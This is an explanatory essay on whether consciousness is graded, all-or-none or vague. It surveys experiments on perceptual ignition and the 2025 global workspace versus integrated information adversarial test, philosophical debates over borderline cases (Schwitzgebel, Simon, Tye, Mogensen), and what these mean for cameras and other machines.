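*Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the leading physical theories can't exclude panpsychism (the view that experience is everywhere) without drawing an arbitrary line. It starts from the small networks of Herzog and colleagues and asks why one should stop at neurons.

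The argument removes one requirement at a time:

1. Global workspace theory requires information to circulate globally, but "global" only means throughout some system, and the system can be small. Local feedback therefore does the same job.
2. Feedback is a chain of events in time. If neuron A makes B fire, and B makes A fire again, one can write this as A at time 1, B at time 2 and A at time 3, which contains no loop. A longer exchange differs from this one only in length.
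3. Feedback is in any case everywhere, because an electron affects other particles, which then affect the electron.
4. Higher-order theories require one state to represent or predict another. But if X causes Y, then Y carries some information about X, and perfect prediction can't be necessary because our brains don't achieve it.

The essayist concludes that the remaining differences between a brain and an electron are differences of degree. They find it more promising to require a complicated combination of processes, but this risks producing a theory of human brains rather than of consciousness in general. In a note added in 2022, the essayist withdrew part of the case, saying that global workspace theory may only describe what accompanies consciousness in humans and that the points about higher-order theories may partly rest on misreadings.

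The second step is weak even without this correction, because writing down a loop's history as a chain doesn't remove the loop from the system. A timetable lists the stops of a circular bus route in a straight line, but the bus still comes back to where it started.

A commenter objected more generally that although a recurrent process consists of one-way steps, it doesn't follow that each step has whatever the whole has. Four legs and a board make a table, although none of the five pieces is a table. But the commenter added that you can also eat off a single piece of wood. The essayist, who sees no good place to draw a line, replied that the difference between the pieces and the table seems to be one of degree too.

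But differences of degree in the parts can produce a difference in kind in the whole. In a lump of uranium, each atom that splits may cause others to split. If each causes 0.9 further splits on average, a single split leads to about ten in total and the reaction dies out. If each causes 1.1, the expected number in the fiftieth round is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and it keeps growing until something stops it. A slight difference in the lump's size can decide whether the reaction dies out or grows enough to power a reactor or explode. A theory of consciousness could likewise draw a non-arbitrary line by requiring feedback strong enough to sustain itself, which two passing electrons don't have.

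This means consciousness can be a matter of degree without being everywhere, but it doesn't supply a criterion that excludes trivial systems. For example, the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker also comes from self-sustaining feedback.

### Ignition

According to global workspace theory, each stimulus is either conscious or not. *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon* (Windey and Cleeremans, 2015) explains that a stimulus must be strong enough and receive attention to become conscious. Brain activity then suddenly amplifies itself and spreads to many regions, which makes the information available for report. Dehaene and his colleagues call this ignition.

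A well-known test uses the attentional blink. Items flash one after another on a screen, and people watch for two targets. If the second target follows the first within about half a second, they often miss it. In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (2004), Sergent and Dehaene asked people to rate the visibility of the second target, a word, on a continuous scale. People used the scale in an all-or-none way. They either identified the word as well as they did outside the blink or didn't detect it at all.

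Slides from a lecture by Dehaene (2026) show how brain activity developed in a related experiment. The first responses, 96 milliseconds after the word appeared, were the same whether or not people saw it. The responses began to diverge at around 270 milliseconds. By 436 milliseconds, there was a large wave only on trials where people saw the word.

The same average can come from different patterns on single trials. Suppose people rate a faint sound at 40 out of 100 on average. They may have heard it faintly every time, or they may have heard it well on half the trials, rating it 70, and hardly at all on the others, rating it 10. The ratings vary much more in the second case, with a standard deviation of 30. If perception switches on suddenly, this variation should be greatest for sounds near the threshold.

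Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, looked for this pattern in 20 people who listened for vowels in noise. All 20 people's audibility ratings varied most near the threshold, where the ratings formed two groups, one around 0 per cent and one above 50. Their brain activity, measured by EEG, began to split in the same way 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound. This happened even when people had a different task and didn't have to report the vowels, so the split doesn't just reflect a decision about what to answer.

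In the model that best fit these data, activity could still increase with a vowel's loudness once someone had heard the vowel. So an experience could begin suddenly and still vary in clarity.

### Evidence for gradual perception

Other experiments found no sudden switch. *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* (Overgaard, 2006) challenged Sergent and Dehaene's conclusion. A review in *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* reports that later researchers found intermediate ratings for masked shapes, faint stripes and moving dots. Sergent and Dehaene had also found them for masked words, and a follow-up found them for words during the attentional blink, which had seemed the clearest all-or-none case.

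Instead of asking people to rate how visible something was, researchers can ask them to reproduce what they saw, for example by picking its colour from a wheel. If people either see the colour or guess, a harder task should make more of their answers random without making the rest less precise. *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception* reports this pattern. But Karabay, Wilhelm and colleagues, in *Two Faces of Perceptual Awareness During the Attentional Blink*, used similar methods and found that awareness during the blink can be gradual as well as discrete. *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* uses a model with a single continuous scale, and no separate state of seeing nothing, to account for the answers of 112 adults in four kinds of experiment, including the blink and masking.

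Windey and Cleeremans propose that both sides are right, but about different kinds of experience. If you glimpse 5 per cent of the red word BOW, you see the same red as someone who glimpses 95 per cent, but you need all three letters to read the word, because two of them spell something else. So experience of colours and lines should be graded, while experience of words and numbers should be closer to all-or-none. In one experiment, people judged either the colour or the numerical size of the same coloured numbers, and their accuracy and visibility ratings both rose more abruptly when they judged the number. But an experiment that compared colours with words did not find the expected difference in how often people used the middle of the rating scale.

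The proposal explains many of the conflicting results, but probably not all. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* reports that people's awareness of what a scene showed became more graded when a task they were doing at the same time was harder. The kind of picture stayed the same, so how suddenly people become aware of something also depends on what else they are doing.

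The ratings can also be ambiguous. A common scale includes the answer "brief glimpse", but as *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* points out, someone who chooses it may have been dimly conscious of a clear picture or fully conscious of a dim one. In Lee's terms, we don't know whether the light was low or there was little in the room to see. Only low light would correspond to a degree of consciousness in the sense that matters for the camera.

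### The 2025 adversarial test

Supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory have also tested their claims against each other. They and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the experiment and on which results would count against each theory. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 256 people. Of these, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

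Everyone saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of ignition in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, because the person's experience changes both times. Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain, and synchrony between areas there, would last as long as the picture stayed.

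| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and disappears | 123 of 655 prefrontal electrodes responded when it appeared; none showed the predicted pair |
| Activity at the back that lasts as long as the picture | Found at 25 of 657 electrodes |
| Sustained synchrony within the back of the brain | Not found |
| Prefrontal activity carries what people see | It distinguished faces from objects, but not one face or object from another |

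The missing second burst is a serious problem for global workspace theory, because the method could detect such pairs and did so at ten electrodes in visual areas. A later search without the planned time limits found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but they came earlier than the theory predicted. The missing synchrony is a less certain problem for integrated information theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where part of it should have appeared. The consortium declined to declare a winner. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of global workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data.

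The test provides little evidence about whether perception starts suddenly, because people saw every picture clearly and there were no unseen ones for comparison. The prefrontal responses to the start of a picture fit ignition well enough. But if a person's experience can change from a face to a blank screen without a detectable second burst, ignition may not be necessary for every change in experience.

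### From one brain to other things

Even if further experiments proved that human perception is all-or-none, consciousness could still come in degrees. The volunteers were conscious throughout, whether or not they saw the word, so the experiments show how a new item enters an experience that is already going on. A person might be more conscious than a bee even if each word either enters the person's consciousness or stays out of it.

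Gradual perception also would not show that consciousness comes in degrees. A picture could come into view little by little for anyone who is conscious, even if all conscious creatures were equally conscious and cameras had no experience.

Nor can we use a sudden switch as a marker of consciousness in machines. Imagine a camera that refocuses and saves a clip whenever its software gives a face a score above 0.5. In daylight it always reacts to your face, and in the dark it never does. At dusk, random noise in the chip moves the score between 0.48 and 0.52, so the same face sometimes triggers both operations and sometimes neither. The camera's activity splits into two groups and varies most near the threshold, as the listeners' did. In people, this pattern is interesting because it goes with reports of hearing or not hearing a vowel, and the camera gives us no such reports that we have reason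 to trust.

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the next test of the two theories, which will extend the evidence beyond humans to monkeys and mice. Both animals have a cortex, so researchers know roughly where to look for ignition. To apply the results to a camera, they would first have to decide what counts as ignition in a machine. If the camera at dusk met their description, they would have another trivial system to explain.

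## A sharp line, a grey zone or no line

A long series of systems could run from a photodiode to a human being, with each system differing from the next by one small part. A reader's comment on *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, describes the first few steps. A single light-sensitive cell registers only brightness. Two cells are enough to infer the light's direction. A dozen provide far less than an image by our standards, since a human eye has about 100 million receptors, but they would be a great improvement for an animal that had only one. Later systems add connections between the sensors, then a short memory, then muscles, and living cells gradually replace the electronics.

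If the photodiode has no experience and the human does, there must be a change somewhere between them. The view that consciousness comes in degrees, starting at zero, leaves open whether every system in the series is definitely at zero or definitely above it.

### The four options

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, lists four possibilities:

- Nothing is conscious, not even the human.
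- Everything is conscious, including the photodiode and each particle in it.
- There is a sharp boundary, so that one system in the series is not conscious and the next one is.
- Some systems in the middle are borderline cases, which means that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that they are conscious.

One of these must be right, and he defends the last.

A case can be borderline even when we know all the relevant facts. A man can be borderline bald even if someone has counted every hair on his head. A borderline case of consciousness is also different from an experience that is hard to classify. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, the philosopher Michael Tye (2023) describes a patient whose dentist starts drilling before the anaesthetic has fully worked. The patient may be unable to say whether the feeling is pain or pressure, but definitely feels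 something.

Saying that everything is conscious doesn't easily avoid the problem of where to draw a line. If a single electron is conscious, is every pair of electrons another conscious thing? The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles, so there are about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ possible groups of them. Most panpsychists will want to count you as a conscious whole, but not the combination of your left shoe and the Moon. They then need a boundary between groups that have a shared experience and groups that don't, which again raises the question of whether the boundary is sharp.

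People who say that nothing is conscious usually reject a concept of consciousness that includes doubtful claims, such as that experience is immaterial. But they still need a word for what you have while watching a film and lack in dreamless sleep. Schwitzgebel suggests "quasi-consciousness", and we can also ask where in the series that begins.

### The case against a sharp boundary

Some properties have sharp boundaries. The number 3.999 is close to 4 but not equal to it, and an electron in a hydrogen atom is either in its lowest energy state or not (leaving aside quantum superpositions). Baldness and greenness don't have sharp boundaries, because they depend on things that vary by small amounts.

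Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness probably has a grey zone, as baldness does, because nearly every scientific theory ties it to something that varies by small amounts. If consciousness depends on broadcasting information, a signal might reach 200 processes in one system of the series and 201 in the next, but nothing in global workspace theory makes 201 special. The same is true of how long a memory lasts, how flexibly an animal learns or how accurately a system represents itself.

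If the first system in the series is not conscious and the last one is, logic seems to require a first conscious system, and so a sharp boundary. The same reasoning implies that if you pull out a man's hairs one by one, a single hair makes him bald. Philosophers known as epistemicists accept this and say that we can never find out which hair it is. Supervaluationists point out that there are many acceptable ways to make "bald" precise, such as having fewer than 10,000 hairs or fewer than 10,001. Some hair makes the difference under each definition, but it isn't the same hair under all of them, so there is no fact about which one it is. Schwitzgebel doesn't rely on either view. If epistemicists are right, his claim is that "conscious" works like "green" and not like "in the lowest energy state".

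A defender of the sharp boundary could compare consciousness to water, which changes little as it cools and then freezes, or to a wooden beam, which bends slightly more with each added kilogram and then snaps. Schwitzgebel replies that many properties change together in these cases. Unlike liquid water, for example, ice can support a coin and be cut into blocks. If consciousness always began this way, we would expect memory, attention and brain activity to change at the same point, but they don't always do so when people fall asleep or go under anaesthetic. Animals also don't fall into two groups, one with all the markers of consciousness and one with none. Even freezing takes time, so a change like this isn't perfectly sharp when examined closely.

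The defender could instead say that consciousness switches on while hardly anything else changes. But then consciousness would make almost no difference to what people say and do, so their words and actions would be poor evidence of it.

The boundary could also be sharp but the change tiny. Schwitzgebel calls this the luminous penny view, since having a penny is different from having no money, even though you can buy nothing in either case. You can picture your visual field shrinking to a small grey dot, which then disappears. He objects that it is hard to find an animal with so little experience. A lizard's eyes and brain process a lot of detail, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably sees much more than a dot. Ants and snails also have fairly complex senses. The search leads down to something like a thermostat, which registers only whether the room is too cold, and Schwitzgebel says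 that similar reasoning led Chalmers towards panpsychism.

This objection assumes that an animal's experience is about as detailed as the information its senses provide. Blindsight gives some reason to doubt this, because people with the condition can use visual information they do not report seeing. A lizard might avoid obstacles unconsciously and experience only a vague brightness. So a luminous penny is harder to rule out than Schwitzgebel suggests, though nobody has yet explained why a particular small change in a brain should produce one.

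### Trying to imagine a borderline case

In *Vagueness and Zombies*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon compares asking whether someone is conscious with asking whether a light is on. He accepts that consciousness, like a light, can be bright or dim. But even a dim light is on, and he argues that a person is likewise conscious at any moment when it is not completely dark inside them.

The comparison has some force, because a borderline case of consciousness is hard to imagine. If you imagine a snail with a faint sense of dampness, you have imagined a conscious snail, and if you take that sense away, you have imagined one that feels nothing. Schwitzgebel himself described this difficulty in the blog post *One reason I'm worried about my concept* (2009), where he wrote that evolution makes a sharp line implausible but that he could not make sense of the alternative.

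Michael Antony turned the difficulty into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). According to Schwitzgebel's summary, Antony holds that to conceive of borderline cases we must be able to picture a series in which some feature gradually changes, as the number of hairs does between a full head of hair and a bald one. He thinks no feature can play this role for consciousness. Having feelings or a point of view can't, because anything with either is already conscious. The number of neurons can't either, because our concept of consciousness is neutral between theories that explain it physically and theories that don't.

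Simon starts from the principle that for every borderline case of a vague word, there is a description that would show a competent speaker why the case is borderline. If you learn that Al is 5 feet 10 inches tall, you can see why he is a borderline case of a tall man in a room of average-sized European men. Simon then appeals to zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to us but have no experience. If we can conceive of them without contradiction, we can't work out from a complete physical description of a snail whether it feels anything. We therefore can't see from that description that the snail is a borderline case.

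According to Simon, descriptions of experience don't help us decide whether the line is sharp either. Someone may seem to drift gradually into sleep even if all their experience stops at an exact moment that they fail to notice.

Schwitzgebel replies that imagining is the wrong test. To imagine a borderline state from the inside, we would have to imagine what it is like, but such a state isn't definitely like anything. If you looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only people who are definitely bald, you would see no borderline cases, but that wouldn't mean there were none. He also compares the test to a pupil's rejecting the square root of −1 because nobody can count 3*i* sheep. In *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), he adds that failing to catch a thief does not show that nobody stole the jewels.

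This explains why we would be unable to imagine borderline cases even if they existed. It isn't evidence that they exist, for which Schwitzgebel relies on the gradual changes in brains and animals. His disagreement with Simon depends on whether people who understand a word must be able to recognise its borderline cases. People often seem to understand words for natural things without being able to do this. In 1500, people used the word "alive" competently, but nobody could have explained why a virus is a borderline case. Simon allows that we might one day develop a vocabulary for describing borderline consciousness.

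One could still object that a man with a few hairs is closer to the border of baldness than a man with none, whereas a toothache seems no closer to being unconscious than a headache. Schwitzgebel answers that some vague categories consist mostly of equally clear cases. Cars, buses and bicycles are all clearly vehicles, although a piece of cardboard used as a sledge is a borderline case.

Geoffrey Hall's *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2022) explores how vagueness in consciousness could make our knowledge of it vague too, and so prevent us from definitely knowing about borderline cases, according to David Papineau's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Tye. If it is indeterminate whether you felt anything a moment ago, it may also be indeterminate whether you know that you did, so looking inward would never give you a clear example of a borderline case. Papineau makes a similar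 point about imagination. If imagining a state from the inside means putting yourself in a state that resembles it, an attempt to imagine borderline consciousness would succeed only in a borderline way.

### Tye's sharp ingredient

Tye used to think that consciousness was vague, giving the example of a tone that slowly fades until you can't tell whether you are still hearing it. He now thinks that you then hear silence, so only *what* you experience is unclear. He cites a 2023 experiment in which people heard one long silence and then two shorter ones separated by a brief noise. They judged the single silence to be longer even though the total length was the same, just as they do with sounds. This is good evidence that people can perceive silence. But the listeners were awake, so the experiment is little evidence about whether there are borderline cases of consciousness as someone goes under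 anaesthetic.

If consciousness has no borderline cases, materialists have a problem, because every physical candidate for consciousness is vague in some way. Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness* gives the example of Francis Crick and Christof Koch's suggestion that consciousness involves neurons firing together about 40 times a second. There are infinitely many exact frequencies near 40, and none is a better candidate than the others. But if consciousness is not physical, it must have appeared suddenly at some point in evolution, without explanation, and Tye finds that hard to believe.

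He therefore divides consciousness into two elements. One is a basic ingredient, "consciousness*", which belongs to fundamental particles such as quarks and electrons. It has no borderline cases and no varieties. The other is representation, which determines what an experience is like. An experience of red is a state that has the basic ingredient and represents red. Representation can grow gradually richer, from mere silence or darkness to a crowded room, and what a state represents can be indeterminate. Quarks have the basic ingredient but represent nothing, so they are not conscious.

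Rocks are not conscious either, although all their particles have the ingredient. Tye compares this with a group of dancers who are each graceful, where the grace of the group depends on how they move together. He proposes that the ingredient passes from particles to a larger system only if the system has states in a global workspace.

Papineau objects that this brings the original problem back. Whether a system has the right arrangement is also vague, so it seems arbitrary that one borderline arrangement should receive the ingredient and a slightly different one should not. Tye tries to avoid this by saying that the transfer happens only when the condition is *definitely* met. He compares it to a nightclub that turns away anyone who is only borderline good-looking. But there is no exact point where someone becomes definitely good-looking, so the doorman would still have to make arbitrary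 decisions.

Goff (2014) argues in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism* that if it is never vague whether something is conscious, and only some large objects are, then the laws that produce consciousness must be so precise that a slight change to one particle could determine whether an object is conscious. Goff finds this deeply implausible.

Even the claim about particles may not remove all vagueness. In a comment on *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), P. D. Magnus imagines a box of electrons from deep space that lack the special ingredient. If a few of them replaced electrons in your body, you would presumably remain conscious. Magnus asks what would happen if they replaced a thousand of your electrons, or all of them. Schwitzgebel suggests that Tye could say one particle with the ingredient is enough, but thinks this would be inelegant.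 He also sees no need for the ingredient if something else explains why we fail to imagine borderline cases.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Borderline cases also affect a well-known argument about whether machines can be conscious. Chalmers imagines Dave watching a loud, colourful basketball game while someone replaces his neurons one by one with silicon chips. Each chip does exactly what the old neuron did, so Dave's behaviour never changes. The end result is Robot, a machine with no living neurons.

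Suppose Robot feels nothing. Then either Dave's experience disappeared all at once when one chip went in, or it faded gradually. Chalmers considers a sudden disappearance implausible because it would require an arbitrary break in the laws of nature. If it faded, then someone halfway along, called Joe, saw dull pink shirts but said and believed they were bright red. Joe is rational and his brain functions exactly as Dave's did, so Chalmers finds it very unlikely that he could be so wrong about his own experience. Chalmers concludes from this "fading qualia" argument that Robot is conscious too. If the argument works, we can't exclude a camera merely because its parts are silicon.

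In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) proposes a third possibility. Suppose experience is a kind of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the activity in Joe's head is still *brain* activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no duller experience that he could misreport. Mogensen compares this with admirers of Aristotle gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of him with gold. At some point it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else.

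Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reasonable definitions of brain activity require between 40 and 60 per cent of the active parts to be neurons, with the definitions spread evenly over that range. If 70 per cent of Joe's active parts are neurons, he definitely has Dave's experience, and if 30 per cent are, he definitely doesn't. At 55 per cent, he has it according to three quarters of the definitions. On some theories of vagueness, the claim that he has it is then true to a fairly high degree, but this doesn't mean that his experience is three quarters as bright as Dave's.

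Mogensen adds that even a sudden disappearance may be less strange than it sounds. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" several times, pressing the pencil more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left.

Mogensen's reply faces a problem if the chips first replace all the neurons that process vision. One would then expect Joe to go blind and keep hearing the game, so he would be badly wrong about his experience. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that any part of the brain's activity is conscious only as part of a pattern that spans the whole. Lamme's theory, among others, doesn't require such a pattern. So Mogensen shows that the fading qualia argument isn't conclusive, but he doesn't show that silicon makes a difference. People who agree with Simon that there are no borderline cases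 can't say it is indeterminate whether Joe has an experience, but they may still be able to accept that Dave's experience disappears suddenly.

Whether machines are conscious might be indeterminate for another reason. Papineau, whom Schwitzgebel quotes, imagines that the Inuit had a word for whale oil before anyone sold them a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. Perhaps nothing about their earlier use of the word settled whether it covered the new product. Similarly, our use of "conscious" may not settle whether the word covers anything that does what our brains do or only living brains that do it. Schwitzgebel doubts this, because he thinks the word picks out one obvious property, even if that property has borderline cases.

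### What could justify a threshold?

People often say that simple machines are not complex enough to be conscious, as Kuipers did when he called them "too simple". But a complexity threshold can be arbitrary. A country that sets its voting age at 18 has good reasons to choose some age, but people's judgement doesn't suddenly improve on that birthday. If someone proposed that a system needs at least 100 trackers to be conscious, we would want to know what changes between 99 and 100.

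Sometimes a small change in organisation does bring a new kind of behaviour. Suppose you have a million units and keep connecting randomly chosen pairs. Let *c* be the average number of connections per unit, and *S* the share of units in the largest connected group. A unit is outside this group only if none of its connections leads into it, and in a very large network the probability of that is e⁻ᶜˢ (with *cS* in the exponent). So

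*S* = 1 − e⁻ᶜˢ

If *c* is 0.9, the only solution is zero, and the largest group in the actual network contains well under 1 per cent of the units. If *c* is 1.1, it contains about 18 per cent, and if *c* is 1.5, about 58 per cent. Once *c* passes about 1, a signal can travel through a large part of the network.

A theory that ties consciousness to broadcasting could use a threshold like this without being arbitrary, because the threshold would depend on how the parts are connected, and something new would begin there. Even a real phase change can leave a narrow grey zone, since in a finite network the change is spread over a small range of *c*. But if the zone is narrow enough, hardly any actual animal or machine will be in it, and we could treat the boundary as sharp for most purposes.

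Mogensen discusses a model by Sebastián and Martínez that is meant to show how experience could switch off suddenly. If *H* is the vividness of an experience and *L* is a number that depends on how many neurons are active, then

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

Vividness can remain steady at about 0.77 when *L* is −0.24, but its only steady value is zero when *L* is −0.26. A small loss of active neurons could therefore end a fairly vivid experience.

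Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness follows this equation. He also points out that vividness still falls continuously, and that the equation alone doesn't determine whether it falls quickly. Once *H* is small, vividness falls at a rate roughly proportional to *H*, so it approaches zero without ever reaching it. If any vividness above zero counts as experience, experience never ends in this model.

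Finding a phase change is also not enough to show that consciousness begins there. A telephone network reaches a point at which most callers can reach each other, and water freezes, but neither becomes conscious. Researchers would need evidence that the threshold matters for experience, such as a finding that people under different anaesthetics stop reporting experiences whenever communication within the brain falls below the same critical level. That would be good evidence about human brains, but applying it to a camera would require a further argument that the same kind of communication has the same effect in a machine.

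### The camera, the classifier and the fire

The table shows where three of the original test cases most naturally fall under each view. It assumes a plain video camera and a standard image classifier whose signals travel only forwards.

| | Video camera | Image classifier | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Everything is conscious | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
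| Sharp boundary with a large change | Probably below it | Probably below it | Below it |
| Sharp boundary with a tiny change | Perhaps a speck of experience | Perhaps a speck of experience | Probably none |
| Grey zone | Probably below it | Probably below it | Below it |
| Tye's view | Only its particles have the basic ingredient | Only its particles have the basic ingredient | Only its particles have the basic ingredient |

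The word "probably" is needed because knowing whether there is a sharp boundary or a grey zone isn't enough to work out where in the series consciousness begins. That depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. If consciousness requires broadcasting or flexible learning, the camera is far below the boundary, but if a simple sensor is enough, as on the luminous penny view, the camera may be above it.

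Even if consciousness has a grey zone, a video camera could still have no consciousness at all. There is no sharp line between being bald and having a full head of hair, yet a man with no hair is definitely bald. This weakens the argument that the camera must be slightly conscious because we can't find a sharp line between it and a person.

A grey zone matters more for complicated machines. A driverless van, or the camera that follows people around a yard, may be near enough the middle of the series to be a borderline case. If the van is one, there would be no yes-or-no answer to whether it is conscious, even if we knew everything about how it works and had the correct theory of consciousness.
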